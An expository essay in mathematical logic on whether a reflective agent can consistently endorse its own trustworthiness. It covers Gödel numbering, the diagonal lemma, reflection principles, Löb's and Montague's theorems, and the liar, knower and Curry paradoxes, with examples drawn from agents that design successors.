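# Can a reflective agent say that its own endorsements are trustworthy? Self-applied trust predicates and the logics that keep them consistent

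## What a self-applied trust predicate is, and the logic needed to discuss it

A self-applied trust predicate is an expression that a reasoning agent can use to say that it endorses a given sentence. The agent may apply it to any sentence of its own language, including sentences that contain the predicate. A reflective agent is one that can describe and reason about its own sentences, proofs and endorsements. Suppose such an agent says, "What I endorse can be trusted." If it means this, it endorses the statement, so the statement also applies to itself. Can the agent say this without contradiction, and if so, in what words and under what rules of inference?

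Logicians first met the problem in predicates unrelated to agents. Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that Gottlob Frege's foundation for mathematics was inconsistent, and Alfred Tarski showed in 1935 that a consistent theory containing arithmetic cannot have a predicate that behaves as "is true" should for all of the theory's own sentences. Smullyan (1986), in *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves*, replaced the formal system with a believer. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, made the problem an engineering question by modelling agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves. Those agents had to prove that their actions met some criterion. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, studied the same kind of trust in agents that maximise expected utility.

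### Theories, proofs and soundness

Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, treats an agent's knowledge base as a formal theory, and a simplified version of one of the thesis's examples is enough to fix the vocabulary. A robot faces some blocks. Its theory has two axioms, which are sentences it takes as given:

On(dotted, black)

∀x∀y (On(x, y) → ¬On(y, x))

The first axiom means that the dotted block is on the black one. The second rules out two things each being on top of the other (∀ abbreviates "for all", → "if … then", and ¬ "not"). The axioms don't directly state whether the black block is on the dotted one, so the robot has to prove the answer. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom, is a logical truth, or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. Here the robot substitutes "dotted" for x and "black" for y in the second axiom,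 which gives On(dotted, black) → ¬On(black, dotted). It then applies modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and A → B to B. The last line, ¬On(black, dotted), is a theorem. Logicians often use "theory" for everything that follows from the axioms; the course text *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a theory as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence A and its negation ¬A. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose someone moves the dotted block to the floor while the robot's camera is off. The two axioms are still compatible, so the theory remains consistent, but the first axiom is now false, so the theory is no longer sound. No proof inside the theory will reveal this. Inconsistency is worse because, in classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. An agent that reasons with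 one endorses everything, so its endorsement carries no information.

A theory of pure arithmetic can also be consistent without being sound. Smullyan (1987), in *Forever Undecided*, imagines a cheque payable "at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks, all of which refuse it. However many banks the holder tries, the person who wrote the cheque can reply that there are others left. Similarly, a theory can prove that some number has a certain property while also proving of 0, of 1, of 2 and so on that this number lacks it. Such a theory is called ω-inconsistent. It need not prove a contradiction, but its theorems cannot all be true.

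### Names for sentences

To talk about its own sentences, the robot needs names for them. In English, we can name a sentence by putting it in quotation marks. Kurt Gödel used numbers, a technique now called Gödel numbering. One version gives each symbol a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". It then encodes a string of symbols by raising successive primes to those numbers and multiplying the results. The sentence 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Because a number breaks up into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the sentence by factoring 90. The details of the scheme hardly matter; Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, asks only that different sentences get different numbers.

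Let ⌜A⌝ be the numeral that names the sentence A, so that ⌜0 = 0⌝ is the numeral 90. Facts about spelling and grammar, such as the fact that one string is the negation of another, then become facts about numbers, and a theory with some arithmetic can prove them. Peano arithmetic, which consists of the usual axioms for addition and multiplication together with mathematical induction, is strong enough to do this, and so is the much weaker theory Q, which has no induction.

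Let E be a predicate in the agent's language, with E⌜A⌝ meaning that the agent endorses the sentence A, and let T be a predicate with T⌜A⌝ meaning that A is true. On(dotted, black) is about blocks, while E⌜On(dotted, black)⌝ is about a sentence and can be true even if the dotted block is not on the black one. The agent needs T, or something like it, to make general claims such as "Whatever I endorse is so", which translates as ∀x (E(x) → T(x)). It can't be translated as "for every x, if E(x), then x", because x takes the place of a name, and a name is not a sentence. The naive principle for T is that T⌜A⌝ holds exactly when A does.

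One candidate for E requires no new vocabulary. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it too has a code number, and whether a list is a proof can be checked mechanically. Gödel wrote down an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the sentence that the second codes. Putting "there is a first number such that" in front of this formula gives the provability predicate, Prov. Prov⌜A⌝ is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the theory proves A. An agent that endorses exactly what its theory proves can take E to be Prov. Its claim to be trustworthy is then the claim that its theory is sound, and Löb's theorem tightly limits how much of that claim the theory can prove. The alternative is to add E as a new symbol and write axioms for it, and those axioms alone then determine what the agent can conclude with E.

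### The diagonal lemma

An agent with arithmetic and a predicate on code numbers already has sentences that behave as if they were about themselves, whether or not its designer wanted them. We can build such a sentence by applying an expression to its own name, as in "The word 'short' is short."

The *diagonalisation* of a formula with one free variable is the sentence you get by replacing the variable with the formula's own name. In the coding above, the formula x = x has the number 2³ × 3² × 5³ = 9000, so its diagonalisation is the sentence 9000 = 9000. Diagonalising is a mechanical operation on code numbers, so arithmetic can express it with a formula D(x, y) that holds when y is the code of the diagonalisation of the formula with code x. For each particular formula, the theory can prove which number y is and that no other number satisfies D.

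The steps below use D to build a sentence equivalent to its own endorsement. They follow Bolander's proof, with E as the predicate.

1. Let α(x) be the formula ∀y (D(x, y) → E(y)). In words: the agent endorses the diagonalisation of x.
2. This formula has one free variable and a code number, ⌜α⌝. Put that number in for x and let G be the resulting sentence, ∀y (D(⌜α⌝, y) → E(y)).
3. G is what comes of putting α's name into α. In other words, G is the diagonalisation of α, and the theory proves D(⌜α⌝, ⌜G⌝).
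4. Assume G. It makes a claim about every y, and in particular about ⌜G⌝: if D(⌜α⌝, ⌜G⌝), then E⌜G⌝. Step 3 supplies the "if" part, so E⌜G⌝ follows.
5. Assume instead E⌜G⌝, and take any y for which D(⌜α⌝, y). Since α has only one diagonalisation, y is ⌜G⌝, and so E(y). That holds for every such y, which is exactly G.

The theory therefore proves G ↔ E⌜G⌝, where ↔ means "if and only if". Because the argument doesn't depend on what E means, it also proves the diagonal lemma: for any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence G for which the theory proves G ↔ F⌜G⌝. For example, F(x) could be "the agent does not endorse x".

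According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), a sentence like G is not strictly self-referential, though mathematically it behaves as if it were. Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, shows that a sentence can be provably equivalent to a statement about itself without being self-referential. For example, 0 = 0 is provably equivalent to Prov⌜0 = 0⌝ because both are theorems, but 0 = 0 is not about its own provability. A stricter test, which Halbach attributes to Georg Kreisel and Leon Henkin, requires the sentence to have the form F(t), where t is a term whose value is the code of the sentence itself.

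Anyone designing E has to know more than which sentences the agent endorses, because what the agent concludes about its self-referential sentences also depends on which formula defines E and how those sentences are constructed. Kreisel gave an example using a term t whose value is the code of the sentence "t ≠ t and Prov(t)". A new predicate Prov\*(x) is defined as "x ≠ t and Prov(x)". The only sentence Prov\* could leave out is the one with code t, which is logically false, so a consistent theory never proves it. Prov and Prov\* are therefore true of exactly the same sentences. Yet Prov\*(t), which ascribes Prov\* to itself, is refutable by pure logic, while the corresponding sentence for Prov is a theorem. The standard diagonal construction applied to Prov\* gives a different self-ascribing sentence, which is provable.

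### Predicate or operator

Most logics of belief instead write "the agent endorses A" as □A, where □ is an operator placed directly in front of the sentence, as "not" is, with no need for a name or code number for the sentence. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, describes the difference as grammatical, in that a predicate takes a term, which may be the name of a sentence, whereas an operator takes a formula.

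The sentence □A contains A itself, so it is always longer than A and cannot be about itself. E⌜A⌝ contains only a number, and a sentence can contain a description of its own number, which is how G works. Self-reference therefore needs no extra assumption with a predicate, but it does with an operator. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, adds the assumption that the agent can reason about sentences φ that satisfy φ ↔ (□φ → ψ). The diagonal lemma guarantees such a φ in arithmetic, but in a modal logic of belief it is an extra premise, which a defender of the logic may reject. Ahrenbach replies that people handle such sentences without trouble, and that game theorists already rely on one when they define common knowledge, which amounts to "A, and everybody knows this".

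Operators have some advantages. Propositional modal logic is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a formula is valid, while first-order logic is not. Some philosophers also hold that people believe propositions rather than strings of symbols, which suits operators better. But operators in their usual first-order form cannot generalise. Bolander gives the examples "Bill knows everything Sue knows" and "some of my beliefs are false". Both need a variable where the operator requires a formula, as does ∀x (E(x) → T(x)). A designer could add a special operator for each such phrase, but would have to write new axioms whenever the agent needed a new phrase.

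Logicians have preferred operators mainly because the predicate approach has a reputation for inconsistency. Perlis argues that the comparison is unfair, because a modal language with the same power to refer to its own expressions and substitute into them runs into the same inconsistencies. That seems right, and it means that the operator is safe largely because the agent cannot use it to state the general claim at issue.

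Banning sentences that look like G doesn't help much either. Bolander points out in the 2005 essay that if an agent can refer to every sentence of its language and makes a claim about all of them, the claim covers itself without any diagonal construction. Self-reference can also happen by accident, as when a robot records "I know nothing about the striped block" and so records something about that block.

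### Believers and proof systems

In the 1986 paper, Smullyan drew "a complete parallelism" between logicians who believe and systems that prove. *Forever Undecided* develops it using an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells a visitor who accepts these rules, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the proposition that the native is a knight, and Bk the proposition that the visitor believes k. The visitor now believes k ↔ ¬Bk.

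Suppose that the visitor reasons by ordinary propositional logic and, on believing p, also comes to believe Bp. Smullyan calls such a reasoner normal. If the visitor believes k, then the visitor also believes Bk, but infers ¬Bk from the native's remark, which is a contradiction. A consistent visitor therefore never believes k. If the visitor instead believes ¬k, then the visitor infers Bk from the remark. A stable visitor, who believes p whenever they believe Bp, then believes k as well and is again inconsistent. A visitor who is normal, stable and consistent therefore never believes either k or ¬k.

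Each step of the argument still holds if we replace the visitor with a theory. The result is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, with a sentence g for which the theory proves g ↔ ¬Prov⌜g⌝.

| Reasoner | Theory |
|---|---|
| believes p | proves p |
| believes Bp | proves Prov⌜p⌝ |
| hears the native's remark | has the diagonal lemma |
| normal: believes Bp whenever it believes p | proves Prov⌜p⌝ whenever it proves p |
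| stable: believes Bp only if it believes p | proves Prov⌜p⌝ only if it proves p |
| never decides about k | proves neither g nor ¬g |

The parallel lets us apply theorems about proof to trust, but it idealises the believer, because an agent's beliefs change while a theory's theorems are fixed. In an example from Perlis, an agent with exactly two beliefs notices this and so acquires a third belief, that it has exactly two, which is false. To deal with this, Bolander distinguishes what an agent knows explicitly (its axioms) from what it knows implicitly (everything that follows from them), and mostly studies implicit knowledge. On this reading, E⌜A⌝ means that the rest of what the agent accepts commits it to A, even if it has not yet thought of A.

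### Sentences, properties and sets

E and T apply to sentences. Much of the older work concerns properties or sets instead, and the three are easy to confuse. "The dotted block is abstract" is a sentence, which is true or false. Being abstract is a property, which things have or lack. Logicians call the set of things that have it, if there is such a set, the extension of the predicate "is abstract". Different properties can share an extension. Being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle are different properties of exactly the same triangles. Likewise, if an agent endorsed all the truths and nothing else, endorsement and truth would have the same extension but still be different properties. The general self-trust claim, ∀x (E(x) → T(x)), requires only that the extension of E lie inside the extension of T.

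A property applies to itself when it is one of the things that have it. The property of being abstract applies to itself because it is abstract, while the property of being a teapot does not, because no property is a teapot. An agent that endorses standards, such as criteria for a good argument, as well as sentences can ask whether "being a standard I endorse" is itself a standard it endorses. To ask this, it has to treat the condition as a property in its own right. Property comprehension is the principle that permits this for every condition expressible in the language. Frege assumed the corresponding principle for sets, which Russell's paradox refuted.

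Bolander's 2005 essay connects the two kinds of self-application by translating truth into sets. Let the name ⌜A⌝ stand for the set of all y such that A, where y does not occur in A. This set contains everything if A is true and nothing if A is false. If T(x) is read as "0 is a member of x", then T⌜A⌝ holds exactly when A does, so the naive principle for truth becomes a special case of the naive principle for sets. If a collection of instances of the truth principle leads to a contradiction, so do the corresponding instances of the set principle.

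## Stating exactly what the agent is to say about itself

An agent that announces "I trust my own outputs" might mean any of several things, some much easier to grant than others. The weakest is that it never endorses a contradiction. If the agent endorses whatever follows from its endorsements, one contradiction would commit it to every sentence, including 0 = 1. It can therefore state its consistency as

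¬E⌜0 = 1⌝

For some sentences, the agent needs to trust only that its endorsements are consistent. Suppose that E is provability in a theory containing arithmetic, and that the agent endorses "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". If that sentence were false, the theory could prove its negation by taking a counterexample and checking every pair of smaller primes. The theory would then be inconsistent, so a consistent theory can prove the sentence only if the sentence is true. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, show more generally that consistency is equivalent to the trustworthiness of all theorems stating that every number has some property that a simple computation can check.

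Consistency guarantees much less about sentences of the form "some number has property P". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if we add to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the enlarged theory is still consistent. An agent that reasons with it is consistent too, but endorses the false claim that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from Peano's axioms.

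### From one output to all of them

Trust in one named output is the conditional E⌜A⌝ → A for a particular sentence A. This conditional adds nothing if the agent has already proved A, and it is the consistency claim if A is 0 = 1. The release schema consists of all these conditionals, one for each sentence of the language. It implies consistency, because 0 = 1 is one of those sentences, but the agent with the false axiom shows that the converse fails.

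What the agent can prove about its own endorsements depends on whether it has a particular proof or only knows that one exists. For any particular list of sentences p, Peano arithmetic proves "if p is a proof of A, then A". If p is a proof of A, the theory can prove A by following the steps in p. If p is not a proof of A, the theory can verify this mechanically, and the conditional holds because its "if" part is false. But when the agent knows only that some proof of A exists, it has no particular list to check, so this argument fails. *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (Nogina, 2014) shows that reflection principles combining explicit proofs with mere provability form an infinite hierarchy of different strengths.

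The schema also leaves a gap between instances and generalisations. Let φ(n) be a formula about numbers, and let ⌜φ(n)⌝ name the sentence obtained by putting in the numeral for n. *Uniform reflection* consists of the sentences

∀n (E⌜φ(n)⌝ → φ(n))

one for each formula φ. It implies the release schema, and for provability it is strictly stronger.

Łełyk and Nicolai argue that anyone who accepts a theory of arithmetic is already committed to uniform reflection for it. The theory proves "if p is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" for each particular p and n, so adding all these conditionals as axioms yields no new theorems. They assume that two theories carry the same commitments if there is an efficient way of turning proofs in either into proofs in the other. They also assume that if a very weak theory proves that every instance of a formula is an axiom, then whoever accepts the axioms is committed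 to the generalisation. Uniform reflection follows from these two assumptions. The argument relies mostly on the second, and an agent that declines to generalise in this way can reject the conclusion without contradicting itself.

The strongest claim is a single sentence, "everything I endorse is true":

∀x (E(x) → T(x))

When E is provability, logicians call this *global reflection*. It needs T as a new symbol because, by Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all of arithmetic. According to *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017), global reflection implies every instance of uniform reflection if T satisfies minimal conditions. The condition needed here is that the agent can infer φ(n) from T⌜φ(n)⌝. Uniform reflection does not in general imply global reflection. *Cognitive Projects and the Trustworthiness of Positive Truth* (Zicchetti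 2022) discusses KF, a set of axioms that Solomon Feferman based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. Adding uniform reflection to KF does no harm, but adding global reflection makes KF prove that a liar sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it is not true, is both true and untrue.

With a suitable T, the general sentence implies uniform reflection, which implies the release schema, which implies consistency. In general, none of these implications reverses.

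Demski and colleagues instead say that one decision-maker (the trustor) trusts another (the trustee) if it would not prefer to modify the trustee, given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, and trust is always relative to a specific set of possible modifications. The definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and AI systems that leave people free to correct them. The paper's theorems give conditions under which certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

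This disposition cannot be placed in the ordering above. An agent might know that everything its successor endorses will be true and still want to change it, because the successor will use those truths to pursue a different goal. Conversely, an agent might leave an error-prone successor alone because every available modification would make it worse. If no modifications are available, the agent trusts its successor trivially.

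### The menu of principles

A designer who adds E as a new symbol has to choose axioms and rules for it. These are the main candidates.

| Principle | In symbols | In words | Why an agent might want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A → E⌜A⌝ | If A is so, the agent endorses A. | It misses nothing. |
| Release | E⌜A⌝ → A | If the agent endorses A, A is so. | It can rely on an endorsement without redoing the work. |
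| Necessitation | from a proof of A, infer E⌜A⌝ | The agent may declare that it endorses whatever it has proved. | It can report its own results. |
| Converse of necessitation | from a proof of E⌜A⌝, infer A | Having proved that it endorses A, the agent may assert A. | It can use what it proves about itself. |
| Distribution over implication | E⌜A → B⌝ → (E⌜A⌝ → E⌜B⌝) | If the agent endorses "if A, then B" and endorses A, it endorses B. | It can combine its endorsements. |
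| Introspection | E⌜A⌝ → E⌜E⌜A⌝⌝ | If the agent endorses A, it endorses that it does. | It can reason about what it has endorsed. |

Capture and necessitation look alike, but only capture applies to sentences the agent has merely assumed. Suppose a robot has no information about whether a striped block is on the table. With capture, it can assume that the block is there and infer that it endorses this claim. In classical logic it can then conclude, "If I don't endorse the claim that the block is on the table, it isn't there." That conclusion is absurd, because the robot hasn't looked. Necessitation doesn't allow this reasoning, since it applies only to sentences the robot has already proved.

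Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, defends capture for a notion of proof on which any proof of A must be recognisable as one, so that a proof of A readily yields a proof that A is provable. Weaver is more suspicious of release because it "globally affirms the validity of all proofs", including proofs that use release itself. The converse of necessitation avoids this blanket guarantee because the agent must prove E⌜A⌝ before it can assert A.

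Capture implies both necessitation and introspection, and release implies the converse of necessitation. Release guarantees little by itself, because an agent whose E applies to no sentence satisfies it and can also truthfully say that everything it endorses is true. Capture also guarantees little by itself, since it holds whenever E applies to every sentence. A useful self-trust claim therefore needs an E that applies at least to what the agent proves, and a T that doesn't apply to everything.

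### Four situations in which self-distrust gets in the way

Weaver describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which an agent should be able to act but cannot justify doing so. A machine reasons in a consistent theory S that contains Peano arithmetic, and it may perform an action only once it has proved a sentence A. For example, a machine that controls a railway may install a new signalling program only once it has proved that the program never turns two conflicting signals green.

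In the first situation, the machine builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S, so it can conclude Prov⌜A⌝. But it can't infer A from this, because it can't prove that S is sound. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

There may be no written proof for the machine to retrieve. Suppose the machine shows in one page that a certain procedure would write out a complete proof of A with more lines than there are atoms in the visible universe. The machine again knows Prov⌜A⌝, this time about its own reasoning, but it will never finish the proof it needs in order to act.

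In the third situation, the machine may go into service only when it has proved the generalisation that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S. The machine can show that, for any particular number g, S proves that g does not code such a proof. If g does not code one, S can prove this by a mechanical check. If g does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g does not. The machine has therefore proved that every instance is provable in S, but the generalisation is the consistency of S, which S cannot prove.

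The example also answers a question from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who asked whether a suitably designed theory could always prove ∀n A(n) when it proves ∀n Prov⌜A(n)⌝. Weaver answers that no consistent theory can do this if it contains Peano arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

For the fourth, suppose only one damaged record about the signalling program survives. The machine proves that the record is either a certificate from an exhaustive test, in which case A is true, or an assistant's report of a proof, in which case A is provable. It has therefore proved A ∨ Prov⌜A⌝ (∨ means "or"). Either alternative seems enough to permit installation, but the machine can't tell which holds, and it can't infer A from the disjunction.

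Changing the permission so that Prov⌜A⌝ counts as well as A solves the problem for the assistant's report and the proof that is too long to write. It doesn't help with the damaged record, because the machine has proved neither A nor Prov⌜A⌝. It also doesn't help in the service example, because it would let the machine act on Prov⌜∀n A(n)⌝, and the machine has only ∀n Prov⌜A(n)⌝.

A cruder remedy is to delete "it is provable that" wherever it occurs and check whether what remains permits the action. Weaver rejects this because it can turn a true statement into a false one. Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Deleting the references to provability leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

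The designer could instead add a truth predicate that applies only to sentences of the original theory. But the machine now reasons in the enlarged theory, and if it learns that A has a proof there that uses the new predicate, it again cannot infer A from the existence of that proof.

The release schema, Prov⌜A⌝ → A, would resolve all four examples. It would let the machine derive A from Prov⌜A⌝, and so from the disjunction, and its instance for 0 = 1 is the consistency statement that the machine needs before it can go into service. Other generalisations may need more than the schema, namely uniform reflection, which would take the machine from ∀n Prov⌜A(n)⌝ to ∀n A(n). But by Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can prove Prov⌜A⌝ → A only when it already proves A, so the machine cannot consistently adopt the whole schema for its own provability predicate.

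### The acceptance checklist

Leitgeb (2007), in *What Theories of Truth Should be Like (but Cannot be)*, lists eight norms for a theory of truth and shows that no theory can satisfy all of them. They include the naive principle that T⌜A⌝ holds exactly when A does, for every sentence A. An agent that only wants to vouch for itself need not insist on that principle, but it does need a logic that meets these six demands:

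1. The agent can write its self-trust claim as one sentence. It cannot assert an infinite list of instances, or use the whole list as a premise.

2. The agent can assert that sentence, and the sentence covers the theory in which the agent asserts it. Suppose that the agent reasons in S and adds the axiom "everything S proves is true". It now reasons in a stronger theory, and the axiom does not cover what the stronger theory proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) describes how logicians repeat this step, even transfinitely many times, but each new axiom still concerns the theory before it.

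3. No contradiction follows, even inside the truth predicate. Zicchetti counts a theory of truth as trustworthy only if it passes two tests after we add global reflection for it. It must not prove any sentence of the form A ∧ ¬A (∧ means "and"), and it must not prove T⌜A ∧ ¬A⌝ either. KF fails the second test.

4. No false arithmetic and no ω-inconsistency follows. These need separate checks. FS, a theory of truth due to Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, proves only correct arithmetic but is ω-inconsistent. Leitgeb's objection to such theories is that we can no longer interpret them as being about the objects they were meant to describe. Here those objects are finite sentences coded by ordinary numbers, so an agent using such a theory could not mean by "everything I endorse" what its designer intended.

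5. The logic resolves all four of Weaver's situations. It must do so without also permitting actions on the strength of falsehoods, as the deletion remedy would.

6. Ordinary reasoning survives. Leitgeb treats classical logic as the default because mathematics and much of science presuppose it, and would rather complicate the axioms for truth than change what "not" and "or" mean. This demand allows for degrees. An agent that gives up classical logic only for sentences containing E or T can still reason about blocks and signals as before.

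## Testing the claim for contradiction: Russell, the liar, the knower and Curry

The third demand on the acceptance checklist is that no contradiction follows. Most of the obvious ways to write the self-trust claim fail it, and a few short derivations show why. Several of them assume surprisingly little about the agent, so it helps to check line by line which principle causes the contradiction.

### A property and a reviewer

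Russell's 1902 letter to Frege concerned predicates that cannot be predicated of themselves. The same problem arises for properties, since an agent that accepts property comprehension can derive a contradiction from the condition "x does not apply to itself".

1. By comprehension, there is a property r such that, for every x, r applies to x if and only if x does not apply to x.
2. Since r is itself one of the things that x can stand for, r applies to r if and only if r does not apply to r.
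3. If r applied to r, then by line 2 it would not. So r does not apply to r.
4. By line 2 again, r does apply to r, which contradicts line 3.

Suppose an office advertises for one of its reviewers to endorse exactly those reviewers who do not endorse themselves. The reasoning in lines 2 to 4 is unchanged if we replace "applies to" with "endorses". But line 1 is now only a job description, and the contradiction proves that nobody in the office fits it. The agent cannot dismiss r in this way, because comprehension implies that r exists, so if there is no such property, comprehension is false.

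The derivation uses no arithmetic and no truth predicate. An agent that accepts unrestricted comprehension for its standards is therefore inconsistent even if it makes no claim about trust.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only significant difference between Grelling's paradox and Russell's is that Grelling's is about predicates instead of sets. Call a predicate heterological if it is not true of itself. "German" is heterological because it is an English word, and "deutsch" is not heterological because it is a German one. If "heterological" is heterological, then it is not true of itself, so it is not heterological. If it is not heterological, then it is true of itself, so it is heterological.

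A designer who gives up comprehension loses only some properties. Grelling's version is harder to avoid, because the diagonal lemma gives any agent with arithmetic a closely related sentence L that is equivalent to "the agent does not endorse L".

### The liar

Suppose that the agent's theory contains both capture (A → E⌜A⌝) and release (E⌜A⌝ → A).

1. L ↔ ¬E⌜L⌝, by the diagonal lemma.
2. E⌜L⌝ → L, by release.
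3. E⌜L⌝ → ¬E⌜L⌝, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬E⌜L⌝, from line 3, since E⌜L⌝ would refute itself.
5. L, from lines 1 and 4.
6. L → E⌜L⌝, by capture.
7. E⌜L⌝, from lines 5 and 6, which contradicts line 4.

If E is the truth predicate T, then capture and release together are the naive principle, and this is a proof of Tarski's theorem.

The two principles cause different amounts of trouble on their own. Lines 1 to 5 use only release, and they show that L is true but the agent doesn't endorse it, which is not a contradiction.

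Capture without release is worse, because in classical logic it makes the agent endorse both a sentence and its negation. Suppose L holds. Then capture gives E⌜L⌝, while line 1 gives ¬E⌜L⌝. This is a contradiction, so L is false, and by line 1 the agent endorses L. Capture also applies to ¬L, which we have just proved, so the agent endorses ¬L as well. An agent with capture therefore cannot truthfully make even the weakest self-trust claim, that its endorsements are consistent.

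### Montague's theorem

Richard Montague showed in 1963 that replacing capture with the weaker rule of necessitation does not remove the contradiction. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (Ghari 2014) gives a seven-line proof that differs from the derivation above only at the end. The theory has proved L at line 5, not assumed it, so necessitation gives E⌜L⌝ without line 6.

Release and necessitation are therefore inconsistent in any theory with enough arithmetic to prove the diagonal lemma. Tarski's theorem is a special case, because a predicate that satisfies the naive principle satisfies both.

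This is a problem for the self-trust claim, because the release schema would have settled all four of Weaver's situations. Writing the claim as one general sentence, ∀x (E(x) → T(x)), doesn't help if the agent can also infer A from T⌜A⌝ under any assumption. It can then prove E⌜A⌝ → A for every A, and the same derivation works.

If a theory proves A exactly when it proves Prov⌜A⌝, it has two rules, necessitation and its converse. These rules do not make the schema A ↔ Prov⌜A⌝ a theorem for every A, and by the liar derivation no consistent theory with arithmetic could prove every instance. Ghari remarks, on the basis of the rules, that provability satisfies the naive truth principle, but that principle requires the schema, which is easy to confuse with the rules.

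### Endorsing one's own reliability

The knower paradox came out of a puzzle about a surprise test. A teacher announces, "You will have a test tomorrow, and you can't know it beforehand." If the students can know this, they can know that there will be a test, so the announcement is false. Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, reduced the puzzle to a statement that doesn't mention tests or days. In terms of endorsement, that statement is "the agent endorses the negation of this sentence".

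Their theorem does not need full necessitation. As stated in Gorbow (2023), *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, it needs only three assumptions: (1) release; (2) the agent endorses every instance of release, E⌜E⌜A⌝ → A⌝; and (3) closure, meaning that if arithmetic proves A → B and the agent endorses A, then the agent endorses B. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence K that arithmetic proves equivalent to "the agent endorses ¬K".

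1. K ↔ E⌜¬K⌝, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Let R be the instance of release for ¬K, which is E⌜¬K⌝ → ¬K.
3. Arithmetic proves R → ¬K. For if R and K both held, K would give E⌜¬K⌝ by line 1, and R would then give ¬K.
4. E⌜R⌝, because the agent endorses release.
5. E⌜¬K⌝, from lines 3 and 4 by closure.
6. K, from lines 1 and 5.
7. ¬K, from line 5 by release, which contradicts line 6.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to reject line 4, where the agent endorses its own reliability. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) does this in a logic without necessitation. Whatever the agent knows is still true, but the agent no longer knows every instance of this principle, and a suitable weakening of that knowledge restores consistency. This is a reasonable treatment of knowledge, since people can know things without knowing how reliable they are. For a reflective agent, however,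 it gives up the claim being tested. An observer could say that the agent is trustworthy, but the agent would not endorse every part of that judgement.

Gorbow instead changes how the agent expresses reliability, using the general sentence E(x) → T(x) and weaker rules for T. The resulting system is consistent and has necessitation. But it extends FS, so it is also ω-inconsistent, which violates the fourth demand on the checklist.

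Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that an idealised believer gets into trouble if it believes in its own reliability, even when the theory drops release and so allows the believer to be mistaken. Lines 1 to 5 still hold for this believer because their premise is the agent's endorsement of release, not release itself. Two more lines follow if the agent has introspection.

6. E⌜E⌜¬K⌝⌝, from line 5 by introspection.
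7. E⌜K⌝, by closure, since arithmetic proves E⌜¬K⌝ → K.

The agent now endorses both K and ¬K. The theory that describes the agent remains consistent, since it contains no guarantee that what the agent endorses is true. But the agent's endorsements are inconsistent, and if it also applies modus ponens to them, it endorses every sentence.

An agent might assert only that it never endorses both a sentence and its negation, without claiming to be right. This weaker assumption is still inconsistent with necessitation, distribution over implication and introspection, a result Ghari states as the "believer paradox", due to Paul Égré. A short proof uses the liar sentence L.

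1. E⌜L⌝ → E⌜¬E⌜L⌝⌝. Necessitation applies to the theorem L → ¬E⌜L⌝, and distribution does the rest.
2. E⌜L⌝ → E⌜E⌜L⌝⌝, by introspection.
3. The agent does not endorse both E⌜L⌝ and ¬E⌜L⌝, by the assumption of consistency.
4. ¬E⌜L⌝, from lines 1 to 3.
5. L, from line 4 by the diagonal lemma.
6. E⌜L⌝, by necessitation, which contradicts line 4.

If E is provability, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but the argument applies to any predicate that obeys the same rules. So an agent with these other abilities is inconsistent if it proves even the weakest claim in the ordering, its own consistency.

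### Curry's sentence

Nearly all of these arguments use a sentence that denies something about itself or its own endorsement. A designer could try to forbid such sentences by never allowing E in the scope of "not". Curry's paradox still arises under this ban. Let A be any sentence, for instance "the new signalling program never turns two conflicting signals green", and let C be a sentence equivalent to "if the agent endorses C, then A".

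1. C ↔ (E⌜C⌝ → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. E⌜C⌝ → C, by release.
3. E⌜C⌝ → (E⌜C⌝ → A), from lines 1 and 2.
4. E⌜C⌝ → A, from line 3. The rule that permits this, contraction, lets a reasoner who has assumed something once use it twice.
5. C, from lines 1 and 4.
6. E⌜C⌝, by necessitation.
7. A, from lines 4 and 6 by modus ponens.

The machine has now proved that the program is safe without examining it, and with a different choice of A, the same seven lines prove that the program is unsafe.

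The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* explains that the argument does not essentially involve negation and also has versions for sets and properties. The property version starts from the condition "if x applies to itself, then A". The derivation uses only the rules for "if". Classical logic treats "if B, then A" as equivalent to "not B, or A", which contains a negation, but the derivation also works in logics where this equivalence fails, provided they keep contraction and modus ponens.

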